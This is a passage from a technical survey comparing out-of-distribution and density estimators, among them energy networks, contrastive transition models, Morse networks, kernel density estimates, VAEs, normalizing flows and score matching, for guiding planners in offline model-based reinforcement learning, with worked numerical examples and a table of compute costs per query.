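$$\sum_i \big\lVert x_i - y_i + \sigma^2\,\nabla_y E_\theta(y_i)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Each training step adds noise to a batch of transitions, computes their energies and backpropagates to the inputs to obtain $\nabla_y E_\theta$. It then differentiates the squared error with respect to $\theta$, which means differentiating through that gradient. This double backpropagation takes more compute than a training step in ordinary regression. A planner that only compares energies, such as CEM, needs just one forward pass per batch of transitions.

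An ordinary denoising network takes less computation to train and also yields the score gradient. But the size of its correction equals $\sigma^2$ times the size of the score gradient, which does not measure coverage, so it is not an energy. Boney and colleagues compared an ordinary denoiser with DEEN on 1,000 samples from a mixture of one-dimensional Gaussians, with noise of width 0.5. The denoiser gave a reasonable estimate of the score gradient, while DEEN gave smooth estimates of both the gradient and the energy.

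The noise level $\sigma$ is the main setting. DEEN learns the density of the noisy data, which for a finite set of recordings is the same blurred density that appears in Suh and colleagues' error bound. Heavy noise fills gaps and flattens the energy. In the speed example, noise of 0.5 lowers the energy at 4 m/s from 8 above the minimum to 4. Light noise makes the gradient hard to learn. At 3 m/s the true energy has slope 4, so with $\sigma = 0.01$ the correction to learn is $0.01^2 \cdot 4 = 0.0004$ m/s, while the random noise around it is 25 times larger. Training must average about 600 noisy samples to reduce that noise to the size of the correction. Light noise also keeps the training samples close to the recordings, so the energy farther away is extrapolated.

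Separate clusters in the data cause another error, which Song and Kingma describe for score matching in general. Suppose 90% of the delivery robot's recordings come from the corridor and 10% from the kitchen, with none in between. Multiplying the corridor's density by 0.9 adds a constant to its logarithm, which doesn't change the gradient, so the training objective is practically the same whatever the energy difference between the two places. If both clusters are equally spread out, the kitchen's energy should be $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ higher than the corridor's. A network that makes it 20 higher fits just as well, and a planner using that network would avoid the kitchen altogether. One remedy is to train at several noise levels, with the largest wide enough to connect the clusters.

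### Contrastive training of a transition model

*Offline Transition Modeling via Contrastive Energy Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses an energy function as the dynamics model. Its energy-based transition model (ETM) scores candidate next states, with $p_\theta(s'\mid s,a) \propto e^{-E_\theta(s,a,s')}$, and predicts one with low energy.

An energy function helps when the next state can change abruptly. For a ball rolling towards the edge of a table, the energy as a function of the ball's next height can have two minima, one at the tabletop and one 70 cm below it. As the starting position passes the edge, the second becomes the deeper one. The lowest-energy height therefore jumps even though the energy itself changes smoothly, so the model doesn't have to smooth over the edge as an ordinary network does.

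For each recorded transition, Langevin dynamics generates false next states under the current energy, and the network learns to pick the recorded one out of $K$ candidates. With $s'_0$ as the recorded next state, the loss, known as InfoNCE, is

$$\ell = -\log w_0, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-E_\theta(s,a,s'_j)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} e^{-E_\theta(s,a,s'_k)}} .$$

Suppose the recorded next speed is 2.3 m/s and the three negatives are 2.4, 2.9 and 9.0 m/s.

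| Candidate | Energy $E$ | $e^{-E}$ | Weight $w$ | Energy after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 m/s (recorded) | 1.0 | 0.3679 | 0.574 | 0.57 |
| 2.4 m/s | 1.5 | 0.2231 | 0.348 | 1.85 |
| 2.9 m/s | 3.0 | 0.0498 | 0.078 | 3.08 |
| 9.0 m/s | 8.0 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 8.0005 |

The loss is $-\ln 0.574 = 0.56$. Its derivative is $1 - w_0 = 0.43$ with respect to the recorded energy and $-w_j$ with respect to each negative's energy. The last column shows a gradient step of size 1, as if the network could change each energy separately. This step lowers the loss to 0.31. Most of the increase in energy goes to 2.4 m/s, the most plausible wrong answer, and almost none goes to 9.0 m/s.

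Chen and colleagues use 16 candidates and 50 Langevin steps per negative. They also add a penalty wherever the energy's slope with respect to the next state exceeds 5. Without this penalty, the network can overfit by forming narrow energy wells around the recorded transitions. The gradient-following sampler then produces poor negatives, which degrade training.

They justify the loss as a cautious form of maximum likelihood. Because short chains only approximate the model's density, the method minimises the worst case over all sampling distributions close to the one the chains produce. In the solution, the weights $w_j$ are larger for negatives with low energy.

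*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) derives a version of the loss in which each $e^{-E}$ is divided by $p_n$, the density that produced the negatives. Chen and colleagues omit this division, which changes the scale of the energy, and the best energy then satisfies $e^{-E} \propto p_{\text{data}}/p_n$. If the sampler worked perfectly, $p_n$ would be proportional to $e^{-E}$, so $e^{-2E}$ would be proportional to $p_{\text{data}}$ and every energy difference would be half its true size. With short chains the distortion is unknown, so energy differences from an ETM are not reliable log-density ratios.

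A more serious problem for OOD detection is that the loss compares the energies of next states only for the same state and action. Adding 100 to all four energies in the table changes neither the loss nor the predictions, and the same is true of adding any function of $(s,a)$ to the energy. Training therefore does not determine whether an unfamiliar state and action have higher energy than familiar ones. Maximum likelihood and denoising avoid this problem if they model the full transition.

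The ETM predicts the next state by running Langevin dynamics on it while holding the current state and action fixed. This takes about five times as long as one pass through an ordinary network. Dai and Du note that, for energy models in general, such a search may miss the global minimum, so its result can depend on the starting point.

Chen and colleagues found that ordinary networks had smaller errors than the ETM in 16 of 20 tasks when tested on data held out from the training set. But when the models trained on recordings from one controller and predicted transitions from others, the ETM's errors were considerably smaller for both simulated robots tested.

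### Negatives that are too easy

A negative's weight falls exponentially with its energy. If all three negatives in the table had energy 8, the loss would be 0.003 and training would nearly stop, even if the network could not distinguish 2.3 from 2.4 m/s. Dai and Du recommend noise close to the data, because a classifier that can easily separate the two learns little about the data.

In high dimensions, almost all random negatives are easy for the network to reject. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real next states usually lie near a manifold, a surface of much lower dimension. Suppose a state consists of 1,000 numbers but can vary in only ten directions. On average, a random perturbation has 1% of its squared length along those directions, and the rest makes the state impossible,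 so the network can reject the perturbed state without learning which of the possible states the action leads to. Langevin dynamics can in principle turn random noise into harder negatives, but it needs many steps.

Their method, MC-ETM, starts from the recorded next state instead. It first trains an autoencoder on the recorded next states. The encoder $f_e$ compresses a state into a short code, and the decoder $f_d$ reconstructs the state from it. For each transition, MC-ETM then makes negatives in four steps:

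1. Encode the recorded next state and add noise: $\tilde z = f_e(s') + \sigma z$, with $z$ standard normal.
2. Run Langevin dynamics on the code, using the energy $E_\theta(s,a,f_d(z)) + \lVert z-\tilde z\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$, where $z$ is now the moving code.
3. Decode the result into a state.
4. Continue the Langevin dynamics on the state itself, using $E_\theta(s,a,s') + \lVert f_e(s')-\tilde z\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$.

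The squared-distance terms keep the chains near the perturbed code, and therefore near the recorded next state. Movement in code space produces plausible states that do not follow from this action. The last step is needed because the decoder can only output points on its learned surface. Without it, no negatives would lie off that surface, and training would not raise the energy there.

Fang and colleagues use 20 negatives per transition. Their codes have five numbers for a simulated hopping robot and ten for simulated running and walking robots. If the code is too short, the decoder cannot reproduce valid states. If it is nearly as long as the state, adding noise to the code is as uninformative as adding noise to the state. Prediction has the same two stages. It starts from a random code or an ordinary network's encoded prediction and, during policy training, takes 30 steps on the code and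 then 30 on the state. Prediction takes five to six times as long as with an ordinary network, and training one energy model takes five to seven hours on one graphics processor.

Two illustrative experiments test the energy model and the new negatives separately. In the first, the state $s$ and action $a$ are single numbers between −1 and 1. The next state is 1 if $s \ge 0.5$ and −1 if $s \le -0.5$. In between, it is $1 - \sin a$ if $|a| < 0.5$ and 0 otherwise, so the next state is discontinuous along several lines in the $(s, a)$ plane. The training data contain noise of width 0.05 and are sparser towards the corners. The paper reports 10,000 training points in the main text but 100,000 in the appendix.

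An ordinary network averaged across the jumps and predicted states that never occur. A diffusion model, which generates predictions by gradually removing noise, captured the jumps better, but its samples scattered so widely that its error was higher than the ordinary network's. The energy model followed the jumps and had the lowest error. This experiment omitted the autoencoder because a one-dimensional state leaves nothing to compress, so the results support energy-based transition models but not the harder negatives.

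The second experiment uses a nonlinear map to embed the state and action in high-dimensional spaces. The paper plots the learned energy on a two-dimensional slice through a true transition, with one axis along the manifold and the other perpendicular to it. The standard ETM's energy was rugged and shallow. MC-ETM's energy also had local irregularities, but it rose sharply off the manifold. Harder negatives are expected to have this effect, but the paper shows it in only one plot and gives no error values.

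Prediction errors on the simulated robots are firmer evidence. Fang and colleagues trained each model on one dataset and tested it on others, and MC-ETM usually predicted more accurately than the standard ETM. After training on medium-quality recordings of the hopping robot, the mean error on random behaviour was 0.037 for MC-ETM, 0.122 for the standard ETM and 0.063 for an ordinary network. The standard ETM did worse than the ordinary network in this test, so its advantage on unfamiliar data is less dependable than Chen and colleagues' results suggest. MC-ETM was sometimes less accurate than the standard ETM. After training on random behaviour of the walking robot, its error on data that mixed medium and expert behaviour was 2.01, against 1.17 for the standard ETM.

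MC-ETM detects OOD inputs using the energy left after the search for a next state. Fang and colleagues take a high value to mean that the state and action are unfamiliar, although the loss does not fix the energy's level. In a test on the running robot, the final energy still correlated with the prediction error at 0.79. The unfamiliar samples in that test were made by adding noise, so the result may not carry over to states that a planner reaches by exploiting the model. The best thresholds ranged from −10 to 5 across tasks, which might be expected if the energy's level is partly arbitrary.

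### Morse networks

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, use a Morse network, which has a bounded output. A network $f_\psi$ maps a state and action to an embedding, a list of numbers, and a kernel converts its distance from a fixed target $t$ into a certainty:

$$M_\psi(s,a) = e^{-\lambda\lVert f_\psi(s,a)-t\rVert^2}.$$

The certainty is 1 when the embedding equals the target and approaches 0 far from it. Here $\lambda$ is a kernel scale, not a penalty weight. An embedding at distance 1 has certainty 0.37 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.02 with $\lambda = 4$. The energy is $-\log M_\psi = \lambda\lVert f_\psi(s,a)-t\rVert^2$, which cannot fall below zero. But the network could still map every input to $t$, so it needs negatives too. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt pair recorded states with actions $a_u$ drawn uniformly from the allowed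 range:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[-\log M_\psi(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data},\;a_u\sim\text{uniform}}\big[M_\psi(s,a_u)\big].$$

The first term pulls recorded pairs towards the target and the second pushes random actions away. In a small test with two states, each with four clusters of recorded actions, the network identified all eight clusters.

For a given state, let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be the density of the recorded actions and $u$ the uniform density. An ideal network minimises the loss $-\beta\log M + uM$ separately for each action, so its certainty is $M = \beta/u$, capped at 1. The certainty is therefore 1 for any action that the recorded controller chose more often than a random one would. Because the certainty is a capped version of $p(a\mid s)$, it is a poor guide to coverage.

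Training also doesn't raise the energy at unseen states, because every negative uses a recorded state. In the delivery robot's storeroom, the certainty depends on where the network happens to place the embedding. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt acknowledge that the network extrapolates poorly to such states, so they end an imagined rollout when the product of its certainties drops too low. This can work if the certainty drops while the rollout is leaving the data, but not if a familiar action carries it to an unseen state.

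Uniform actions also become easy negatives as the number of motors grows. With six motor commands between −1 and 1, a random action falls within 0.1 of a given recorded action on every command about once in a million draws. A gradient penalty partly compensates by preventing abrupt changes in the certainty, so actions near the recorded ones also receive high certainty.

### Choosing a method and detecting failed training

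DEEN is the simplest choice for a planner that already has a dynamics model. It scores the full transition, needs no sampling and has one main setting, the noise level. Maximum likelihood should in principle do better when the data form separate clusters, but only if the sampling chains cross between clusters, which short chains that start at the data rarely do. Song and Kingma show that contrastive divergence with a single, very small Langevin step reduces to score matching, so this version has the same difficulty with separate clusters.

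An ETM predicts more slowly than an ordinary network, but it is a good choice when the dynamics are discontinuous and an ordinary network smooths over the jumps. Generating negative samples with an autoencoder makes sense when states have many more dimensions than degrees of freedom, provided the autoencoder reconstructs held-out states well. Neither method makes energies comparable across different states and actions, so anyone who needs an OOD score for planning should test how well the energy works as one or train a separate score. A Morse network suits rollouts that start from recorded states, where the main risk is an unusual action. Its certainty score is bounded, which also makes settings easier to reuse, and Srinivasan and Knottenbelt used one kernel scale for all their locomotion tasks.

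When the energy is flat, each loss has a known value. InfoNCE equals $\ln K$, or 2.77 for 16 candidates. DEEN's implied denoiser returns its input unchanged, so its squared error stays at $\sigma^2$ per dimension. A Morse network that gives certainty 1 everywhere has a loss of 1. For InfoNCE, a loss near $\ln K$ can also mean that the negatives are almost indistinguishable from the data, while a loss that quickly falls to zero suggests that they are too easy to distinguish. To tell these cases apart, one can replace a recorded next state with one from a similar transition in which a different action led to a different state. If the energy hardly rises, the network has not learned the effect of the action.

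Spurious low-energy regions do not show up in the loss, because it is computed only on the recordings and the points used in training. A direct test is to run many energy minimisations from random inputs and from transitions the planner has chosen, for longer than the chains used in training. An end point is suspect if its energy is as low as that of typical recordings but no recording lies nearby. Finding no suspect points is weak evidence that none exist, since other starting points may lead to other minima. Retraining with the suspect points as negatives can raise their energy, but the planner may then find new ones. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt considered updating the Morse network on imagined rollouts and noted that this would introduce the instability of adversarial training and require more computation.

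## Training density, distance and gradient estimators

Besides energy networks, other OOD scores measure the distance to the recordings or estimate a normalised density, and some networks output only the direction towards better-covered inputs. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need per query, which matters because a planner makes thousands of queries per decision. *LeWorldModel* (2026) plans with a latent world model, using CEM with 9,000 imagined rollouts per plan, so scoring every step of a five-step plan takes 45,000 queries.

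### Distance to the recordings

The simplest OOD score is the distance from a query state to its nearest training states. *ATLAS* (2026), a method for planning with latent world models, samples 50,000 training states, standardises each coordinate so that metres and radians are comparable, and averages the distance to the 50 nearest. It applies this score to the states on an expert's path through each test episode and splits the episodes at the median score. In a two-room navigation task, LeWorldModel succeeded in 75% of the episodes nearer the training data and 41% of those farther away, though the farther episodes may also be harder for other reasons. A planner can score only predicted states, and Tian and colleagues found that OOD scores computed from these barely separate successful plans from failed ones.

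Mahalanobis distance fits one mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to all the recordings and computes $(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, without searching the recordings. This takes little compute, but Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) note in *OOD-RL-Bench* that it assumes roughly elliptical data. With recordings at 0 and 1, the distance reaches its minimum of zero at 0.5, where there is no data.

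A kernel density estimate (KDE) places a small Gaussian on each of the $N$ recordings and averages them:

$$p_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\, e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ the width, or bandwidth. This is the blurred density from the Lipschitz bound, and also the density that a DEEN learns. Suh and colleagues show that it is a distance in disguise. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-\sigma^2$ gives

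$$-\sigma^2\log p_\sigma(x) = \underbrace{-\sigma^2 \log \sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}_{d_\sigma(x)^2} \;+\; \sigma^2\log N + \frac{n\sigma^2}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

The last two terms do not depend on $x$. (The paper's appendix has $2\pi\sigma$ in the final logarithm, but the correct Gaussian constant has $2\pi\sigma^2$.) The nearest recording contributes the largest exponential in the first term. As $\sigma$ shrinks, that exponential dominates the sum, and $d_\sigma(x)^2$ approaches half the squared distance to the nearest recording. Maximising the blurred density is therefore the same as minimising a smoothed distance to the data.

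Take recordings at 0 and 1 with $\sigma = 0.5$. For a query at 2, the half squared distances are 2 and 0.5, so

$$d_\sigma(2)^2 = -0.25\,\ln\!\big(e^{-8} + e^{-2}\big) = 0.499.$$

The recording at 0 is too far away to matter, and the result almost equals the true value of 0.5. At 0.5, both recordings are equally near:

$$d_\sigma(0.5)^2 = -0.25\,\ln\!\big(2e^{-0.5}\big) = -0.048.$$

The true value is 0.125. Each recording contributes the same amount, which lowers the result by $\sigma^2 \ln 2 = 0.173$, to $-0.048$. The smoothed distance therefore depends on how many recordings are nearby as well as on the distance to the nearest one. The negative value is harmless because a constant can be added.

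| Query | True half squared distance | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (recorded) | 0 | −0.032 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.048 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.500 |

With $\sigma = 0.5$, smoothing has also moved the minimum to the empty midpoint, which scores better than either recording, so a planner that minimised this distance would settle there. Reducing $\sigma$ to $0.1$ makes the midpoint a local maximum again, and descent from either side ends at a recording. Suh and colleagues prove a general version of this, called data stability, in which gradient descent on the exact smoothed distance almost surely ends at a recorded point if $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero. Starting with a large $\sigma$ is still useful because the wide kernels give a gradient far from the data.

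Computing the exact sum requires going through every recording at every query. Tumay and colleagues use only the 100 nearest recordings, which they find with a fast search index. Suh and colleagues tried to train a network to output the smoothed distance, but each training target required a pass through the whole dataset, and they could not reach good performance in a reasonable time. Mittag and colleagues warn that KDE also becomes less reliable as the dimension grows or if the bandwidth is wrong.

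### Autoencoders: a bound and an error

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder with random codes. For an input $x$, its encoder outputs a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over codes $z$, and its decoder outputs $p(x\mid z)$. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-density:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

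The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs $x$. The second penalizes codes that are unusual under $p(z)$, which is usually a standard Gaussian. The gap between the bound and the true log-density depends on how well the encoder fits each input, so it can distort both rankings and gradients. Tumay and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging over several sampled codes with importance weights, which takes several decoder passes.

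Other planners use only the reconstruction error. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) trains a VAE on the image features that its world model predicts. For each predicted state in a CEM rollout, it computes the mean squared difference between the features and their reconstruction, and adds a multiple of this error to the plan's cost.

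The likelihood bound and the reconstruction error can disagree completely. In the robot-speed example, suppose the encoder maps a speed to $z = (x-2)/0.5$ and the decoder maps it back. A speed of 12 m/s gets the code 20 and decodes to exactly 12 m/s, so the reconstruction error is zero, but the second term of the bound adds a penalty of about $20^2/2 = 200$. Real networks rarely extrapolate this accurately, but Mittag and colleagues list the same weakness, that an expressive autoencoder can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs too well.

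Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalization* that VAEs often average several kinds of recorded action into one that nobody took. If the delivery robot sometimes passed the kitchen counter on the left and sometimes on the right, a VAE may accept a plan that drives straight at the counter.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow learns an invertible function $f_\theta$ that maps the data to a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the log-density:

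$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(f_\theta(x);\,0, I\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant corrects for stretching. For the robot speeds, $f(x) = (x-2)/0.5$ doubles the length of every interval, so the correction adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. At 3 m/s the log-density is $-2.92 + 0.69 = -2.23$, which matches the Gaussian formula.

In a large network the determinant would take a lot of computation, so RealNVP, the flow that Tumay and colleagues use, builds $f_\theta$ from coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the inputs unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the rest, so the determinant is the product of the scales. One pass through six of these layers gives the exact density, and backpropagation gives its exact gradient.

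"Exact" here refers to the flow's own density, which may fit the data badly. Because $f_\theta$ is continuous and invertible, the flow cannot split one Gaussian into separate pieces. If the recordings come from a corridor and a kitchen, the flow must place some density on states between the two, and a planner may find those states. Even when the flow fits well, high-dimensional likelihoods can mislead for other reasons.

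A continuous flow replaces the layers with a velocity field $v_\theta(x,t)$ that moves noise at $t=0$ to data at $t=1$. The density along a path falls wherever the field spreads nearby points apart. To score $x$, a solver follows its path back to the noise and adds up that spreading, which is the divergence of the field:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v_\theta(x_t,t)\,dt .$$

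The computed log-density is exact apart from the solver's error. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that an accurate value usually takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, and that solvers restricted to ten or fewer give very inaccurate values. The computation needed for the exact divergence also grows at least in proportion to the dimension. Ai and colleagues train a second output to predict the average divergence over a long jump in time, which cuts the number of evaluations about a hundredfold on image datasets. This gives a learned approximation to the log-density, which they did not test in a planner.

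In high dimensions, programs usually estimate the divergence with random vectors. This adds noise to the OOD score, which worsens the optimizer's curse. Using the same random vectors for every candidate reduces the problem.

### Learning the gradient without the density

A planner that improves its actions by gradient steps needs only the slope of the log-density. Score matching (where "score" means the score gradient) trains a network $s_\theta(x)$ to output this slope. The natural objective is the mean squared difference between $s_\theta(x)$ and $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, but $\nabla_x\log p(x)$ is unknown. Rewriting the objective removes the unknown term but introduces the trace of the network's matrix of derivatives. *Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions* (2026) notes that this trace takes too much computation in high dimensions. For a 32 × 32 image, computing it directly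 takes 1,024 backward passes.

Denoising score matching avoids the trace. It adds Gaussian noise to a recording $x$ to get $x'$ and trains the network to point from $x'$ back to $x$. Suh and colleagues do this at a series of noise levels $\sigma_k$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_k \sigma_k^2\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert s_\theta(x',\sigma_k) - \frac{x - x'}{\sigma_k^2}\right\rVert^2\right].$$

The factor $\sigma_k^2$ keeps the small noise levels, whose targets are large, from dominating the loss.

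The method works because squared-error regression learns the average target at each input. Suppose the recordings are at 0 and 1, $\sigma = 0.5$, and a noisy sample is at 2. The sample came from 1 with probability 0.9975, which gives a target of $(1-2)/0.25 = -4$. Otherwise it came from 0, and the target is −8. The average is −4.01, which equals the derivative of $\log p_\sigma$ at 2. Training requires no density or normalising constant, and each step uses a small batch instead of the whole dataset. Unlike DEEN, the method needs no double backpropagation.

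Weighting each recording by its kernel gives the same average without training. *Behavioral Score Diffusion* (2026) plans with score gradients computed this way from recorded trajectories. On four systems, it reached 98.5% of the reward of a planner with a dynamics model and beat retrieval of the nearest recorded trajectory by 18 to 63%. These results show that kernel-weighted gradients can guide planning, but the method has no learned dynamics model whose errors a planner could exploit.

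An accurate density estimate can have an inaccurate gradient, so differentiating it is not a safe substitute for learning the gradient. In a counterexample from Suh and colleagues, adding a ripple $\alpha\cos(\omega x)$ to a function changes its value by at most $\alpha$ but its slope by as much as $\alpha\omega$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\omega = 1{,}000$, the value is off by at most 0.01, while the slope can be off by 10. In the robot-speed example, the log-density has slope −4 at 3 m/s, so the ripple could reverse the slope and send a gradient planner away from the data. The ripple would barely affect CEM, because it changes the difference in log-density between any two speeds by at most 0.02.

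An accurate gradient can also give poor values. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) recovers the log-density, up to a constant, by adding up the score gradient along a straight line from a reference point $x_0$:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(x_0) + \int_0^1 s\big(x_0 + t(x-x_0)\big)^\top (x-x_0)\,dt .$$

This takes many network evaluations, and small errors accumulate along the line, especially where it crosses an empty region. *Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (2026) points out that the output of a freely trained network may be non-conservative, meaning that it isn't the gradient of any function. The sum then depends on the path, so the same state can get different densities. Such a network can still provide a useful direction, but it can't rank plans. An energy network avoids this problem because its gradient always comes from a single function.

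An energy network trained by denoising learns its energy only up to an additive constant (*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, 2026). If the network takes the noise level as an input, each level has its own unknown constant, so a planner should not compare energies across levels. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) adds a second training objective that fits how the log-density changes with the noise. In one test, the model had to infer the size of a square region whose noise level differed from its surroundings by comparing the log-densities for different sizes. It found the right size when trained with both objectives, but not when trained by denoising alone.

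### Three values from a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels, so it provides a score gradient at each level. Getting a scalar value from it is harder, and the available values measure different quantities.

One estimator is a likelihood bound, like a VAE's, with a term for each of about 1,000 denoising steps. Tumay and colleagues evaluate it on only 20 to 50 of these steps, which takes much less computation but makes the bound very loose.

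Another treats the model as a continuous flow. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the formula

$$\log p(x) \approx \log \mathcal{N}\big(x_{\sigma_{\max}};\,0,\sigma_{\max}^2 I\big) - \int_{\sigma_{\min}}^{\sigma_{\max}} \sigma\, \nabla\cdot s_\theta(x_\sigma,\sigma)\, d\sigma ,$$

where $x_\sigma$ follows the path along which the model would carry $x$ into noise. It has the same cost as other continuous flows, and the same random noise if the program estimates the divergence.

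The option that needs the least compute does not estimate likelihood. Wang and colleagues add noise to an action once, denoise it in a single pass and use the distance between the original and the result as the score. They train one denoiser for actions given the state and another for states. They recommend testing several noise levels, since the level affects how well the score separates recorded data from the gaps between it. For recordings at 0 and 1, an ideal denoiser at $\sigma = 0.5$ has an average error of 0.28 at the empty midpoint and 0.22 at a recording, which are hard to tell apart. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the errors are 0.45 and practically zero. But light noise alone is not enough, because the denoiser, like DEEN, then has to extrapolate far from the data.

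### The cost of a query

The table compares the methods for the 45,000-query plan, assuming a million recordings.

| Method | Value | Work per plan | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE, full sum | exact for the blurred data | 45 billion distances | exact for the blurred data |
| Nearest neighbours | exact distance | 45,000 index searches | jumps when the neighbours change |
| VAE bound | lower bound, sampled | 45,000 passes per sampled code | distorted by the gap in the bound |
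| VAE reconstruction error | proxy | 45,000 passes | not a density gradient |
| Coupling flow | exact for the flow | 45,000 passes | exact for the flow |
| Continuous flow | exact up to solver error | 4.5 to 45 million passes, plus divergences | requires differentiating the solver |
| Diffusion, shortened bound | loose bound, sampled | 0.9 to 2.25 million passes | noisy |
| Diffusion, one-step error | proxy, random | 45,000 passes | not a density gradient |
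| Gradient network | none | unsuitable for ranking | learned directly |

Slow density queries are less of a problem in policy training than in planning. With Tumay and colleagues' settings, 1,000 training steps need about 50,000 queries, roughly as many as one decision in the CEM example. Complete training runs on a simulated running robot took 380 minutes with a diffusion model and 614 with RealNVP. KDE, the VAE and the continuous flow fell in between. The network with the slowest queries doesn't necessarily have the slowest training run, because other work takes up much of the time.

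A threshold or penalty weight chosen for one estimator should not be reused for another, because their scores are on very different scales. On the same held-out data from a simulated hopping robot, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.4 for KDE, 5.8 for the VAE, 258 for RealNVP, −8.0 for the continuous flow and 355,134 for the diffusion model. The diffusion model's figure reflects the loose bound. The KDE figure apparently omits the normalising constant, since a Gaussian kernel of width 1 in 14 dimensions cannot give an average below 12.9. These differences in scale do not affect how each estimator ranks inputs, nor do they show which estimator detects unfamiliar inputs best.

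### Local minima in ensemble disagreement

Suh and colleagues object to using gradient planners to minimize ensemble disagreement, because its local minima need not lie near data. With two networks, the disagreement is zero wherever their predictions cross. Suppose the last data point is at $x = 1$ and the difference between the predictions beyond it is $(x-1)(x-3)$. The disagreement rises until $x = 2$, then falls to zero at $x = 3$. A planner that starts at 2.5 and reduces the disagreement will move to 3, away from the data.

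Larger ensembles make such coincidences rarer. If the networks' errors at a distant point were independent normal draws, the standard deviation would be less than a tenth of its true value 8% of the time with two networks and 0.02% of the time with five. But gradient descent can still stop at any local minimum, even a shallow one. On a simulated cart-pole swing-up task, Suh and colleagues used six networks and found that CEM eventually did better than a gradient optimiser on the same ensemble objective. They take this as a sign of local minima, which random sampling can escape.

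That result also limits the objection to the search method, rather than the information in the disagreement. Smoothed distance has local minima too. When $\sigma$ is small, nearly every isolated recording is one, and data stability guarantees only that descent will end at some recording, which may not help with the task. The proof also assumes the exact distance and no reward. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they lose the guarantee when a network approximates the gradient, and that the ensemble has an advantage in extrapolation.

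Disagreement tends to rise away from the data. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) found that classifiers disagreed more at test points with lower estimated density, and that disagreement grew as inputs moved from real examples towards noise. The study tested classifiers of tabular data, not dynamics models.

Evidence from policy training is closer to planning. Tumay and colleagues removed part of the data for three simulated robots and compared density penalties with MOBILE, a method that penalises disagreement among dynamics models. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, MOBILE averaged 104, 95 and 116 on the three robots. The best density penalties, added to a method without an uncertainty penalty, reached 90, 14 and 10. MOBILE penalises the learned value estimates instead of the predicted rewards, so the comparison does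 not isolate the effect of the OOD score. Still, these results give no reason to discard an ensemble that a system already has.

### Matching the estimator to the planner

CEM and other sampling planners only rank candidates, so they need a score's value but not its gradient. In low dimensions, a coupling flow or an energy network is a sensible first choice, and a nearest-neighbour distance is a good baseline because it has little to train. With image features, a VAE's reconstruction error or a one-step denoising error takes little enough compute to be practical, but both are proxies that need testing on the planner's own rollouts. Continuous flows and full diffusion likelihoods suit offline checks of a few finished plans better than the inner loop of a search.

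Denoising score matching is the most direct way to learn the gradients that gradient planners need. An energy network takes more compute to train but also provides a value, which is useful for choosing among several optimised plans. In either case, the gradient has to pass through the dynamics model to reach the actions. Agrawal and colleagues point out that training a model to predict the next state does nothing to make its input gradients smooth. In their maze task, gradient planning reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the real distance, whereas CEM showed almost no gap between the two. After they retrained the model on small perturbations chosen to maximise its error, gradient planning matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time. A good score gradient would not by itself fix bad gradients in the dynamics model. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*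 (2026) identifies instability over long rollouts and local minima as the main difficulties of gradient planning.

Whether gradients are worth this trouble depends largely on how many action values the planner must optimise. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, compared gradient refinement of CEM's best candidates with drawing more samples. They gave both methods the same budget, counting each gradient as three rollouts. Over 52 trained models, refinement added an average of 68 points of return for the ten models that had predicted a large improvement, and 0.2 points for the rest. The largest gains came on a simulated humanoid and dog, whose plans contain 63 and 114 action values. Refinement took 41 milliseconds per decision against 8 for extra sampling, because gradient steps run one after another. Cai and colleagues used no OOD score, and they stress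 that gradients only help find plans the model already ranks highly, so better search will not correct a model that ranks plans wrongly.

A test that takes little compute can catch a bad gradient network before it is used for planning. The test starts from inputs that the planner has visited, takes small steps along the predicted gradient while lowering the noise level, and compares the true distance to the nearest recording before and after. If the distance does not fall, the gradient is wrong where the planner uses it, even if the training loss is low.

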